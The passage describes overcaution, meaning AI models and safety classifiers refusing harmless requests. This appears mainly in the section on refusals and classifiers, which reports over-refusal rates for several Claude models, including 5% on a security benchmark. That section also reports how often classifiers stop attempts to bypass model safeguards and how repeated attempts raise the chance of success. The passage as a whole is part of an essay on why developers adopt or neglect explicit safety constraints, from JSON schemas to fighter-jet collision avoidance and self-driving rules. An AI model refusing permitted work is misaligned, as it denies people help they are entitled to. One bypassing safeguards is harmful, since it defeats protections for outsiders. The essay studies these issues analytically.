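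Providers narrow the guarantee further by accepting only some schemas. In 2025 tests by Geng and colleagues, OpenAI's service accepted 89% of the schemas written for function calls but only 9% of a set of hard schemas from GitHub. Its output complied with nearly all the hard schemas it accepted. The open-source library Guidance accepted 60% of the same hard set, but its output complied with only 69% of the ones it accepted.

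When OpenAI rejects a schema, the developer gets an error message and can simplify the schema before any customer sees the product. A shield with a wrong model usually gives no such warning, and the engineer may discover the mistake only when the drone hits something. In this respect, OpenAI's caution makes a schema constraint less brittle.

Singh and colleagues argue that wrong values inside a valid record are harder to spot than errors in prose, because the record looks correct. Developers adopted structured outputs anyway, so a narrow guarantee was evidently no obstacle in itself. They needed a record that their program could read, and the mask provides that. But a drone's owner needs it not to crash, and a shield alone cannot guarantee that.

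### Refusals and classifiers

For harmful text, the main developers turned to two kinds of learned safeguards, trained refusals and trained classifiers. In a trained refusal, the model itself declines a request because it has learned from examples to do so. A classifier is a separate model that reads the conversation and can block it. Neither needs explicit rules or a logical definition of "harmful", and the parent who asks about detergent has a good chance of getting an answer.

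Trained refusals work far better against openly harmful requests than against determined attempts to get around them. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published tests, reports that the model scored 99.78% on requests that openly break the rules. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an earlier Claude model blocked only 14% of advanced attempts to bypass its safeguards by itself, but more than 95% with classifiers added.

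*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on this system, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. By comparison, XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4% in Chavan's tests. Anthropic kept developing its classifiers despite the higher cost, which suggests that computing cost alone would not have ruled out a symbolic safety layer.

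*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less compute. A simple probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the additional compute at about 1%.

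An average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few users. Someone who looks for weaknesses in a compiled program may be an attacker or may be protecting their own software, and Anthropic's filters block some requests of this kind. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the classifiers triggered on 42% of a benchmark called FrontierBench before the release of Opus 5 and on 5% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but 5% is still a hundred times the rate measured on ordinary traffic to Sonnet 4.5. (The two figures come from different systems, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

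More capable models can push the rate of blocked harmless requests up again. In its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its classifiers for cyber misuse will continue to block some harmless requests because the model's greater abilities call for a wider safety margin. Retraining also changes how often a model itself refuses, whereas a written rule would have stayed the same from one model to the next. The commentary on Opus 4.5 gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

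When a trained refusal conflicts with a schema, OpenAI allows the model to refuse. The schema with the single field `value` shows why some exception is necessary. Under a strict mask, a model that would otherwise decline the request has to supply a number, and a number can't express a refusal. OpenAI's service has a separate field for refusals, which the developer's program can detect. OpenAI doesn't give this reason itself, and says only that the feature follows its existing safety policies. In practice, whether the model produces a record at all depends on its trained judgement, and the explicit rule controls only the format.

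### Two standards of reliability

OpenAI found 93% too low for parsing, yet stopping about 95% of determined attempts counts as a strong result for a safeguard. This is partly because the percentages measure different things. The missing 7% was a share of all the requests in OpenAI's test, so at that rate a million such requests would produce 70,000 broken records. The classifiers' 4.4% is a share of only the attempts to get round the safeguards. If one request in 1,000 is such an attempt (an invented figure), about 44 in a million requests would succeed in getting round them.

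This comparison makes the safeguards look more effective than they are, because people who want a harmful answer can keep trying, whereas no one searches for weak points in a data format. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once.

A program can detect an invalid record and request another, so a model that is right 93% of the time would produce a valid record within two tries 99.5% of the time if its errors were independent. They often aren't, since the model may fail repeatedly on a difficult schema. Each retry also takes time and money. But when a classifier misses a harmful answer, nothing triggers a second try. Developers therefore got near-certainty for the error that was easier to repair, so the seriousness of the error cannot have set the standard.

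A better explanation is that developers could nearly guarantee valid structure but not harmless text. A mask could raise the share of valid outputs from 93% to 100% without blocking any answer the developer's program could use. The only sure way to prevent all harmful text is to refuse everything, so any useful safeguard must accept some missed harm or some false refusals. A classifier can weigh context that a word list ignores. This plausibly gives it a better balance than hand-written rules, but measuring the difference would require testing both on the same traffic.

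The brittleness argument applies only to harm that depends on meaning or perception. The shop's cap on refunds depends on neither, and using a classifier to check it would be less reliable than using a rule. If developers had also left out rules like this one, brittleness could not explain the omission.

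## Who gains and who pays as the explanation

People may not write a safety rule, even a reliable one that takes little effort to write, if they gain too little from it. This explanation combines two claims. The ownership claim is that people adopt a constraint when the party that pays for it also benefits from it. The demand claim is that companies build a constraint when customers ask for it and will pay for it.

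A company can own part of the benefit of a shield and still not demand one. Crashes destroy a delivery company's drones, for example, but the company may not ask for a shield if it has never had a crash or can't tell a good shield from a bad one. With structured outputs, developers write schemas because they own the benefit. Malformed records break customers' programs, not OpenAI's, so OpenAI built the mask in response to customer demand.

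### The developer's own failures

The developers who asked for JSON were the ones whose software failed when the model didn't return it. *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog* (Willison, 2024) records OpenAI staff saying that models often began with a sentence such as "Here is the JSON you asked for", and that developers ended up begging for just the JSON. Atty Eleti of OpenAI said that one failing step could break a whole application. In a demonstration, the model tried to query a table with an operator that the developer hadn't defined, and turning on schema enforcement fixed the bug.

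Retrying was a nuisance, but it didn't cost much. At OpenAI's published launch prices, a hypothetical request with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens would have cost 0.45 cents. If 93% of answers are valid and errors are independent, a million valid answers take about 1,075,000 requests, and the extra ones cost around $340. The code to detect and handle bad records probably cost most developers more. Anthropic advertised its version partly on these grounds, promising fewer retries and a simpler codebase with no failover logic.

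OpenAI charges by the token, so it earned slightly more when an answer failed and the developer tried again. Ownership therefore gave OpenAI little reason to build the mask. It had a strong reason only if customers wanted the feature enough to care which provider offered it.

### Evidence that customers asked

On the day of the launch, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI said developers had requested this feature more than any other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the release to "very popular demand". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI responds to ‘very popular demand’* (2024) also called it the top request. Both articles rely on the company's word, so they count as one piece of evidence, and it comes from a seller with a reason to say its product is in demand.

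What developers did before the launch is better evidence that the problem bothered them. Latent Space (2024), a podcast for AI engineers, recounts that JSON mode became more popular than function calling, even though JSON mode didn't accept a schema, because function calling often failed to match the schema it was given. Developers also wrote and learned open-source tools to get structured output, which takes more effort than requesting a feature.

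Coconote's *Innovative Structured Outputs in OpenAI API*, a transcript of a talk by OpenAI's staff, reports that hundreds of thousands of developers integrated the feature within a few weeks of the launch. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of them kept using the feature or for what share of their requests.

In Anthropic's launch post, Chris Clark, the chief operating officer of OpenRouter, said the feature closed "a real gap for developers" and let teams spend less time debugging tool calls. OpenRouter gives more than four million developers access to models from many companies. The quotation is publicity, but OpenRouter's customers could easily switch to a competitor's model that already enforced schemas, which would have given Anthropic a commercial reason to catch up.

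None of this shows what developers would pay. OpenAI's announcement lists no separate charge for the feature, and the model released with it was cheaper than its predecessor. Developers did accept other drawbacks. Besides the delay with each new schema, they had to turn off parallel function calls to keep the guarantee. OpenAI also excluded schemas from its zero-data-retention option. Willison adds that developers had to mark every field as required, which JSON Schema itself doesn't demand.

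Structured outputs don't stop a model from writing an insult in a text field, although SiliconANGLE's headline called them a "key LLM safety feature" and the article suggested that they would help with toxic content. The developers had asked for programs that didn't break, so their enthusiasm isn't evidence that they wanted protection against harm.

### Losses that fall on other people

Economists who study computer security have long asked why people who could prevent a failure often don't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares cash machine fraud in several countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of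 fraud, while American banks had much less.

According to Anderson, American banks also spent less on security but used the money more effectively. Liability seems to have affected how well banks protected their systems, as well as how much protection they bought. The comparison is between whole countries, which differ in other ways, but it fits the general rule Anderson draws from it, that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails.

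Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument by Camp and Wolfram, who compared an insecure computer to a coal fire because in both cases the owner doesn't bear the full cost of the harm. They proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like those for carbon.

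Ownership has also affected which of two similar technologies people adopted. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) describes early file-sharing systems, designed by academics, that required each user to store and serve a random selection of other people's files. Few people used them. Gnutella and Kazaa, which let people serve only files they had downloaded for themselves, attracted very many users. Researchers had compared the two designs mainly on technical grounds, such as how much searching and storage each required, but Anderson and Moore argue that incentives mattered too.

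The same reasoning leads to different predictions for different AI safety rules. If a shop's refund agent pays out more than a customer spent, the shop loses the money, so it has a good reason to cap refunds. If a delivery drone hits a pedestrian, the company loses a drone, but the pedestrian may suffer nearly all the harm. If someone uses a chatbot's answer to hurt a stranger, the application's developer may lose nothing. Who bears the loss can therefore explain the neglect of rules that mainly protect outsiders, but not a general neglect of safety rules.

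Platform companies have a further reason to avoid safeguards that burden developers. Anderson argues that mandatory security in an operating system "would subtract value" because it makes life harder for the developers whose applications attract customers. A schema makes developers' work easier, while a shield requires an environment model before it is of any use to them. An AI provider that wants developers to build on its service would therefore rather offer the schema.

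Anderson and Moore point out that some security technologies are of little use until many users adopt them, so everyone waits. Secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing protocols had this problem, while SSH and IPsec, two protocols for secure connections, spread because each company gained from using them internally. A shield also works for the first company that installs it, so a lack of other users can't explain its slow adoption.

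### Failures too rare to notice

Even a company that would bear the whole loss has to recognise the risk. At a failure rate of 7%, a developer who tests 100 requests will see about seven bad records, with less than one chance in a thousand of seeing none. But if companies each made 100,000 drone flights a year, with one serious accident per million flights (invented figures), about nine in ten would get through a year without an accident, and could reasonably feel that they didn't need a shield.

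The company would also struggle to tell whether a shield worked, whereas a developer can see the effect of a schema in an afternoon. If a shield prevented 80% of accidents, the chance of ten years without an accident would be 82% with the shield and 37% without it, so an accident-free decade would be only weak evidence that the shield worked.

Anderson and Moore argue that people can't manage security risks better until they measure them better. Insurers could help, because they collect claims from many companies and can charge riskier ones more. In 2006, however, the cyber-insurance market was underdeveloped, partly because one flaw in widely used software can cause losses at many companies at once. Insurers may face the same problem with AI, since many customers rely on the same few models.

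### Buyers who cannot judge a safety layer

A company that does want protection may still be unable to tell whether a product provides it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this can destroy a market, using used cars as the example. In the model, only the owner knows a car's quality $x$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. A car of quality $x$ is worth $x$ to its owner and $1.5x$ to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both.

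Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. Nobody will pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the better half-decent cars leave the market too, and the average car is now worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. In general, at a price $p$ the average quality is $p/2$, and a buyer values it at

$$\frac{3}{2} \cdot \frac{p}{2} = \frac{3}{4}\,p \;<\; p$$

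No price works, so nobody sells a car. Anderson and Moore think software security has a milder form of this problem. Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors don't invest in it. Often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either.

A commercial market for shields could suffer in the same way. One seller's engineers might spend months measuring the wind while another's guess, but a customer who sees no accidents in the first year couldn't tell the two products apart. The careful seller would have trouble charging for the extra work. By contrast, a customer who doubts a provider's schema guarantee can send a thousand requests and check every answer with free software.

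This argument is better at explaining why companies might not sell shields than why people don't use the free ones. A researcher who builds a shield knows what went into its model and can count accidents in a simulator for as long as necessary. Sellers can try to earn buyers' trust with warranties, brand names or certification, which Wikisum's notes on Akerlof list as remedies. Anderson warns that certification can fail if the vendor pays the examiner, because vendors then look for the examiner who will scrutinize their product least.

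### A condition for adoption

A simple inequality shows how these considerations combine. Over a year, let $\lambda$ be the expected number of failures without the constraint, and $L$ the loss that each one causes to everyone affected. The constraint prevents a fraction $r$ of the failures and costs $C$. If the adopter bears a share $s$ of the loss, the constraint pays for itself when

$$s \, r \, \lambda \, L > C$$

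Solving for $s$ gives the break-even share, the smallest part of the loss that the adopter must bear before adoption makes sense:

$$s^{*} = \frac{C}{r \, \lambda \, L}$$

If $s^{*}$ is above 1, the constraint costs more than all the losses it prevents, and even an adopter who bore all those losses should do without it. If $s^{*}$ is below 1 but above the adopter's actual share, the constraint would benefit society as a whole but not the adopter who pays for it.

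The figures below are illustrative. The schema applies to a million requests a year, and the shield covers the 100,000 drone flights from the earlier example.

| | Schema | Cap on refunds | Drone shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures a year without it ($\lambda$) | 70,000 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Loss per failure ($L$) | $0.10 | $200 | $2,000,000 |
| Fraction prevented ($r$) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Total loss prevented a year | $7,000 | $4,000 | $160,000 |
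| Cost a year ($C$) | $700 | $200 | $80,000 |
| Break-even share ($s^{*}$) | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Adopter's actual share ($s$) | about 100% | about 100% | 1% |
| Does the adopter gain? | yes | yes | no |

The shield prevents far more loss than the schema and leaves people $80,000 a year better off even after its cost. But the company loses only a $20,000 drone in each accident, so the shield saves it $1,600 a year. If a court made the company pay more than half of the total loss, the shield would become worthwhile for the company without any change in the technology.

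The other explanations for the neglect of shields fit into the same inequality. Capability cost and specification effort raise $C$, and brittleness lowers $r$. If better software cut the cost of the drone shield by 90%, to $8,000 a year, the break-even share would fall to 5%, but a company that bears 1% of the losses still would not buy it. If instead the cost stayed at $80,000 and errors in the model reduced the fraction of accidents prevented to 30%, the shield would prevent only $60,000 of losses, and no liability rule could make it worth buying.

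Only the 7% failure rate for schemas and the 100% prevention rate were measured, both in OpenAI's test. Shield researchers have measured accidents in simulation, but those rates don't apply to a real fleet and don't measure financial losses. A better estimate for drones would need accident records, insurance claims and the hours engineers spent on the model. The company's share is especially hard to estimate because it depends on courts, insurance contracts and how customers react, and the company may not find out until after an accident.

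The inequality also omits some factors. It treats a sure cost of $80,000 as equivalent to a small chance of a much larger one, though many managers would pay extra to avoid a disaster. A small company, however, can't pay out more than it owns, so it may ignore any loss beyond that amount. A crash could also drive away customers, costing a company far more than its drone even if it never has to compensate anyone.

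### Why providers still paid for learned safeguards

The main objection to this explanation is that AI providers have spent heavily on safety even though much of the benefit goes to outsiders. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Anthropic's first classifiers added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. LongPort's summary of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the classifiers' later cost at about 5%. If providers were willing to pay this much, weak incentives alone can't explain why they passed over symbolic layers, some of which would have cost very little to run.

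The adoption condition strengthens the objection. Let $X = s\lambda L$ be the yearly loss from misuse that a provider expects to bear itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier would prevent 90% of misuse and cost $20 million a year, including the cost of annoying customers with false refusals. A list of forbidden words would prevent 20% and cost $1 million a year.

| Provider's own expected loss ($X$) | Net gain from the classifier | Net gain from the word list | Better choice |
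|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | −$16.4 million | −$0.2 million | Neither |
| $10 million | −$11 million | $1 million | Word list |
| $100 million | $70 million | $19 million | Classifier |

The classifier becomes the better choice once $X$ exceeds about $27 million. A provider with weak incentives would pick the cheap rule or nothing. Real providers picked the expensive classifier, which suggests that they had a lot at stake and expected learned safeguards to prevent much more harm than written rules would. For harmful text, then, the brittleness of written rules explains the choice between the two safeguards better than incentives do.

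A defender of the ownership claim can reply that providers gain more from safeguards than they seem to. A scandal damages the provider's name whichever customer's application caused it. Safeguards may also let a company release a model earlier. OpenAI says it often launches new models with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI receives the revenue from an earlier launch. On this view, heavy spending by providers fits the ownership claim, but it doesn't show that a drone operator or a small software company has the same incentive.

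Another reply draws on Anderson's observation that information technology often has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. A provider can spread the cost of one classifier or schema decoder over all its customers, but it can't do this with a shield, since each environment needs its own model. This helps explain why providers sold schemas and classifiers but not shields, even if they cared equally about all three. This explanation is weaker for simple rules such as spending limits, which a provider could offer as a setting for each customer to fill in.

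OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard shows that some developers do want to set explicit rules. Its two open-weight models classify text against a policy the developer writes and output the reasoning behind each decision. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. In both cases the site that writes the policy also benefits from it, as the ownership claim would predict.

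A learned system interprets the policy, so the developer gets no formal guarantee. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better than the new models, which can also be slow and expensive to run. The new models' main advantage is that developers can change a policy without retraining. OpenAI tested the models with Discord and other organisations before the release but gives them away, so the release shows some interest in written rules but not that anyone would pay for them.

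The providers' spending is a poor test of liability's effect, because no comparable providers faced the same risks while bearing a smaller share of the losses. The banks provide a better test, since they ran similar machines under different rules about who paid for fraud. An equivalent test for shields would compare companies that operate similar robots or drones but bear different shares of the cost of an accident.

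## Safety rules that were adopted in aircraft and cars

Aircraft and cars have most of the problems that seem to have limited the adoption of shields. Engineers have to model how the machine moves, sensors can fail, and braking or climbing unnecessarily is dangerous. Even so, engineers have put explicit safety rules into fighter jets and developed them for road cars. These cases help distinguish the obstacles that prevent adoption from those that only make it slower or more expensive.

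Most of these rules come from the engineering tradition of run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor can take over from a complex untrusted controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as "emerging as the dominant approach for enforcing safety in real world autonomous systems". "Dominant" may be too strong, since they work on the technique themselves and their list of applications mixes systems in service with laboratory robots. Still, their claim is very different from what Pranger and Könighofer write about shields. The two techniques are closely related, and Hobbs and colleagues treat a shield as run-time assurance for an agent that is still learning.

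### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. Its primary controller does the normal work and may be a person, a neural network or complicated software. Its backup controller is much simpler. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify the backup in advance to keep the machine within a region of safe operation. A basic version repeats these steps many times a second:

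1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch discards the command and the backup takes over.
5. The primary controller gets control back when the danger has passed. Some designs return it immediately, while others wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval.

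Like a shield, the monitor looks ahead and rejects commands that would make an accident unavoidable. If a vehicle can brake at a rate $b$ and is a distance $d$ from a wall, its highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{2bd}$$

Suppose a cart can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and the monitor checks it once a second. The cart is 9 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, just under the limit of 4.2. The primary controller issues a command to hold that speed. This would put the cart 5 metres from the wall a second later, where the limit is 3.2, so the switch rejects the command and the backup brakes. After one second of braking, the cart is 5.5 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, again just under the limit.

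This works like a post-shield that always substitutes braking, but it can take much less preparation than a shield that rates every state in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version in which engineers choose one recovery manoeuvre and the onboard computer simulates only that manoeuvre from the current state. This is practical even for machines too complicated for anyone to calculate their full set of safe states. The monitor may intervene too early if a different manoeuvre would have worked, and its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they extend.

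Engineers can also calculate a safe region beforehand and store it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the usual fixed regions take little computation to check but are overcautious for machines with nonlinear dynamics. Other methods avoid the abrupt switch by picking the safe command closest to the primary controller's command, which makes the ride smoother but takes more computing power.

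### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

Hobbs and colleagues call verification and certification the largest barriers to autonomous control in safety-critical systems. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can easily show that a neural network is that reliable. With run-time assurance, the strictest checks fall on the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, and engineers don't have to repeat them each time the primary controller changes. (Hobbs and colleagues add that the primary controller still has to deserve some confidence.)

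ASTM, a technical standards organisation, turned this idea into guidance called F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) covered unmanned aircraft and explains how a manufacturer can give an aviation authority evidence that run-time assurance keeps a complex function within safe limits. The revised edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "unmanned" from the full title and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage.

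ASTM explains in the introduction that the complex function can be software not developed to traditional aerospace standards. But it requires the safety components to meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment sets. The design therefore moves the burden of proof from the large complex function to the small safety components.

The standard was meant to cover learned controllers. The 2021 edition's keywords include "deep neural networks" and "reinforcement learning", and Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 edition directly to learned components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who wrote about the second revision, include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing.

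ASTM intended F3269 as a means of compliance, a way for applicants to meet requirements that an authority already imposes. The standard does not oblige anyone to install a safety layer, but a manufacturer without one might not get permission to fly its product. This gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for the layer that has little to do with how many accidents it prevents. The standard does not show how many aircraft fly with learned controllers on this basis.

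### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has the clearest record in service, though it guards human pilots rather than a learned controller. Fighter pilots can black out in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* gives the Air Force's estimate that such crashes caused 75% of deaths and 26% of aircraft losses in the F-16.

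In the one-manoeuvre simulation described above, the computer repeatedly predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path meets the terrain, the computer carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

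Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. This order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb when there is no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots switch the system off.

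In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Researchers used the results to set a 1.5-second limit for judging whether an automatic recovery was needless. A recovery counts as "nuisance-free" if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late to avoid a crash, since an alert pilot would already have acted. A jet descending at 200 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time, so the system does not intervene until very little room remains.

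The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both pages are undated, so the counts may differ only because one page is older. The totals don't include false fly-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent, but each save is strong evidence because the aircraft was already heading for the ground.

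In tests before the system's introduction, 103 flights produced 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs most of its fighters. If the fly-ups were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 0.2%.

The Air Force owns the jets and trains the pilots, so it bears most of the loss from a crash. A researcher named Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The break-even share in the adoption condition is therefore 1/65, so the system would have paid for itself even if the Air Force bore only about 1.5% of the aircraft losses. The estimate was a forecast that helped win approval and may have been generous, but it would have to be too high by a factor of about 65 for the system to lose money.

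No outside regulator forced the Air Force to install Auto GCAS. A congressional commission recommended that the services give collision avoidance more priority, but only after AFRL had put the system on F-16s.

The work took a long time, even with strong incentives. The pilot study dates from 1995, the joint development programme from 2007, and the first installations from 2014. By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s that already had suitable digital computers. Other aircraft were harder to equip. Taiwan's air force asked for the system, at its legislature's request, after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s had analogue flight controls, and nobody had fitted Auto GCAS to such a jet before. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that the jets still lacked it when another crashed into the sea, and that the defence minister promised to finish the work by the end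 of 2027. A former instructor warned against blaming that crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS needs data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Israel is buying it for its F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

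A terrain map describes ground that does not move, but a car shares the road with drivers whose next move nobody can predict. If the car had to be safe whatever they did, it could not drive at all, because a neighbouring car on any busy motorway could swerve into it.

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software, proposed a way around this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a weaker goal, that the car should never *cause* an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five rules:

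- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still speeding up and needs time to react. If the rear car moves at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

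$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\mathrm{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\mathrm{acc}}\,\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, and $b_{\min}$ is its minimum braking afterward. The front car's maximum braking is $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

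Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the illustrative values are 1 second for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a_{\mathrm{acc}}$, 5 m/s² for $b_{\min}$ and 8 m/s² for $b_{\max}$. The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres during the response time and reaches 22 metres per second. It needs another 22² / 10 = 48.4 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 48.4 − 25 = 44.4 metres.

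If the gap gets shorter than this, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than the assumed limit and doesn't reverse. The rule doesn't depend on how the rest of the driving software works, so the planner can be a learned system.

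The result depends heavily on how hard the car in front might brake:

| Assumed limit on the front car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 36.1 m |
| 8 m/s² | 44.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 49.4 m |
| No limit | 69.4 m |

If the software assumes that the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², but it brakes at 10 m/s², a gap of 44.4 metres is 5 metres too short in the worst case. If the software assumes no limit on braking, it treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since no formula can determine how much caution is reasonable.

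The following-distance rule took one formula and a short proof, but junctions, lane changes and hidden pedestrians need many more definitions. Machine-checked proofs are also demanding. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions in one dimension, along the road. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, RSS deals with planning errors, one of four types of error that Mobileye handles by separate methods. It does not correct perception errors.

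Mobileye had a commercial reason to do this work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a carmaker would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show by testing alone that its cars cause at most one death in a billion hours, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof costs far less. RSS could also help a manufacturer defend itself in court after an accident, because the model assigns responsibility to a car that failed to respond properly, and the manufacturer's records could show that its car did respond properly. This legal benefit is an inference, and a court might not accept Mobileye's definition of reasonable care.

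The evidence of use is weaker for RSS than for Auto GCAS. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) calls it an open and verifiable model, which shows that the company offers it but not how many cars use it. *Tech Stack*, an unofficial compilation, lists RSS as part of SuperVision, a hands-off driving system in production with the carmaker Zeekr. I-Connect007 carried Mobileye's January 2024 announcement that a large Western carmaker had chosen its platforms for 17 models, due from 2026. Mobileye's *Autonomous Driving* page described the company's own robotaxi business as a plan in June 2026.

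In May 2026 Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified its safety approach for Level 4, at which a car drives itself without supervision under set conditions. The certificate covers Mobileye's wider approach and does not make RSS a legal requirement.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

NVIDIA's design comes closest to the original idea of a shield, because the system it guards is a learned driver. Its DRIVE AV software runs two sets of driving programs, or "stacks", in parallel. A neural network trained end to end does the core driving, and a conventional stack adds what NVIDIA calls redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA's wording doesn't establish whether the conventional stack is a monitor that can override the network, as in Simplex, or a second planner whose output the car compares with the network's.

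The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which is already on sale, includes the pairing, and NVIDIA describes the car as built with DRIVE AV. In a January announcement carried by Electric Cars Report (2026), NVIDIA presented the CLA as the software's debut. NVIDIA's *Mercedes Benz* page lists "later this year" as the launch date for the car's more ambitious "Level 2++" driving, advanced assistance that a human still has to supervise. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a larger car with both stacks that is meant for future robotaxis, but that use has only been announced.

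Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars for buyers, gave the CLA its best overall score of 2025. NVIDIA credits the car's active safety features with part of the result. Such ratings give carmakers a reason to pay for accident prevention even when the victims would be strangers. But the score also covers protection in a crash, and it doesn't separate the conventional stack's contribution from the network's.

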